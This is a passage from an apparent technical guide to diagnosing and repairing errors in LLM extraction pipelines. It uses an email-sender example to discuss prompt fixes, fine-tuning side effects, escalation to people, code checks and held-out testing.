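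An optimiser may also reject a repair for unusual inputs. Suppose a new rule raises accuracy on unusual emails from 60% to 90% but lowers it on ordinary ones from 98% to 96%. If 5% of the test emails are unusual, as in the usual mix, overall accuracy falls from 96.1% to 95.7% and the optimiser discards the rule. If half are unusual, accuracy rises from 79% to 93% and it keeps the rule. In the usual mix, a 30-point gain on unusual emails offsets at most a 1.6-point loss on the rest. Either test set is valid, but the developer should choose one deliberately and check accuracy on unusual and ordinary emails separately.

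The trials described earlier modestly support the use of optimisers. Gains were small for prompts with many requirements, but the shift cipher results suggest that automatically written instructions can help with unfamiliar inputs when they supply a missing step.

Manual patches also have side effects. The DocWrangler paper cites earlier work in which developers found that fixing one issue often created others. In the paper's own study, a summarising step had merged "knee pain" and "back pain" into "pain", and two participants replaced it with code that counted exact matches. The code kept the two complaints apart, but it also counted "knee pain" and "pain in the knee" as different complaints. Adding rules can also lower scores on other requirements, as happened in the omission experiment when one prompt contained 19 requirements.

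Developers often add worked examples to the prompt, with mixed results. One DocWrangler participant planned to paste in successful outputs and their source documents, then realised that the documents contained so much irrelevant text that it might obscure what made the outputs good. In the typing-error study, extra examples did little to narrow the performance gap between clean and misspelt text. An example about a celebrity such as Musk might teach the email pipeline to ignore all names in the body, or only names in emails that resemble the example. Testing the pipeline on another email about Musk wouldn't show which it had learned.

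Further training can produce larger gains, but its effects aren't always limited to the problem it targets. Training Llama on error-filled speech transcripts improved its results on clean transcripts almost as much as on error-filled ones, and training a Tülu model on more types of requirement made its answers worse on a general test. A developer who trains a model to do better on one slice of inputs therefore needs to test the others too.

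### Passing uncertain cases to someone else

A pipeline can also pass some inputs to a person or a stronger model. This can prevent harm if the pipeline detects which inputs it would handle badly, though it doesn't fix the cause of the failures.

Developers can run the prompt twice on each email and send the email to a person if the answers differ. Suppose each unusual email has a 60% chance of success on each run and every failure produces the same wrong name. The two runs will disagree on 48% of these emails and both be wrong on 16%. If the person always gets the answer right, the error rate on unusual emails falls from 40% to 16%. Across all emails, the person reads about 6%, and the error rate falls from 3.9% to 0.8%.

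Suppose instead that 40% of the unusual emails fail on every run and the rest never fail. The two runs always agree, so the person sees none of these emails and the error rate stays at 40%. Repeated runs therefore catch errors that come from chance but miss persistent ones, which a generalisation failure is more likely to cause.

Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. In the economics experiment, irrelevant passages made models less accurate, yet the models rated those problems as easier. A second model is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistake as the first.

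A check that doesn't depend on a model's judgment is safer where one exists. Ordinary code can compare the returned name with the "From" line and pass the email on if they differ. This would catch the Musk error even if the model made it every time. DocETL lets users attach checks like this to any step, and when an output fails one, the system retries with information about the failure. The name check would also stop correct answers for emails from a shared helpdesk address, where the name appears only in the signature, so someone has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable.

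Developers can also let the model decline to answer. Husain and Shankar recommend testing this with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable cases. The model passes only if it answers the first group and declines the second, because a model that always declined could otherwise pass. For the email product, the unanswerable cases could be messages from an unnamed address with no signature.

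### The sender error from start to finish

Real pipelines face versions of the sender problem. OpenSanctions, which collects data on people and companies that pose a legal or financial risk, uses models to extract names from enforcement notices. OpenSanctions' *Here's everything that goes wrong when AI does text extraction* explains that its extraction method had to avoid labelling bystanders, such as officials mentioned in a notice, as risky.

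Published tests don't help much with the sender error. LangChain's *Email Extraction*, a public benchmark of 42 real emails from a spam folder, defines the sender only as "The sender's name, if available". When an assistant writes for a director, that definition doesn't settle which of them is the sender. Even a perfect score on 42 emails would rule out only failure rates above about 7%.

The developer should first run the Musk email again, perhaps 20 times, with nothing changed. If the model returns "Elon Musk" every time, the result is probably not due to chance. The developer should then search the mailbox for similar messages, including quoted replies, forwarded news and mail from assistants, and set half of them aside unread.

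Three colleagues then get the prompt and the other half, without the model's outputs. Suppose they agree on everything except the emails that assistants wrote for directors. The prompt needs a rule for those, so the developer defines the sender as the person named in the "From" line, or in the signature if that line names only a department. The table gives invented but plausible results for this version and two later ones, with unusual emails again making up 5% of the total.

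| Version | Unusual emails | Ordinary emails | All emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 60% | 98% | 96.1% |
| Definition added | 72% | 98% | 96.7% |
| Definition added, model sees only the header | 96% | 94% | 94.1% |
| The same, but with the full text for shared addresses | 96% | 98% | 97.9% |

The definition raises accuracy on unusual emails by 12 points. If the gain comes from the assistants' emails, the earlier errors on those emails were specification failures. The model still gets 28% of the unusual emails wrong, although the readers agreed on the answers, so these are generalisation failures. Hiding the body, with the definition unchanged, removes most of them, which is good evidence that names in the body were misleading the model.

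The third version is still worse overall than the original prompt because it hides the signatures on helpdesk mail. A developer who tested only emails about celebrities would have released it. The last version restores the full text for shared addresses and keeps the improvement on emails about celebrities.

The developer has used the same emails to choose among several versions, so the 96% may be too optimistic. The emails set aside at the start provide a fairer test. If the new version gets 88 of 92 unusual ones right, its true accuracy on such emails is probably between 89% and 98%, well above the original 60%. Checking for harm to ordinary emails takes a larger sample. If the change switches 4% of their results from right to wrong or from wrong to right, the developer needs about 780 ordinary emails for an 80% chance of detecting a two-point drop in accuracy.

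The final test should also include kinds of email that played no part in the repair, such as emails from people with uncommon names. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) found that models consistently mishandle thousands of real but uncommon names that resemble something else, such as "Albanir" (Albania) or "Versache" (Versace). A pipeline repaired to ignore Elon Musk could still fail on a sender called Albanir. If it does and the developer edits the prompt again, the next version should be tested on new emails that the developer hasn't read.
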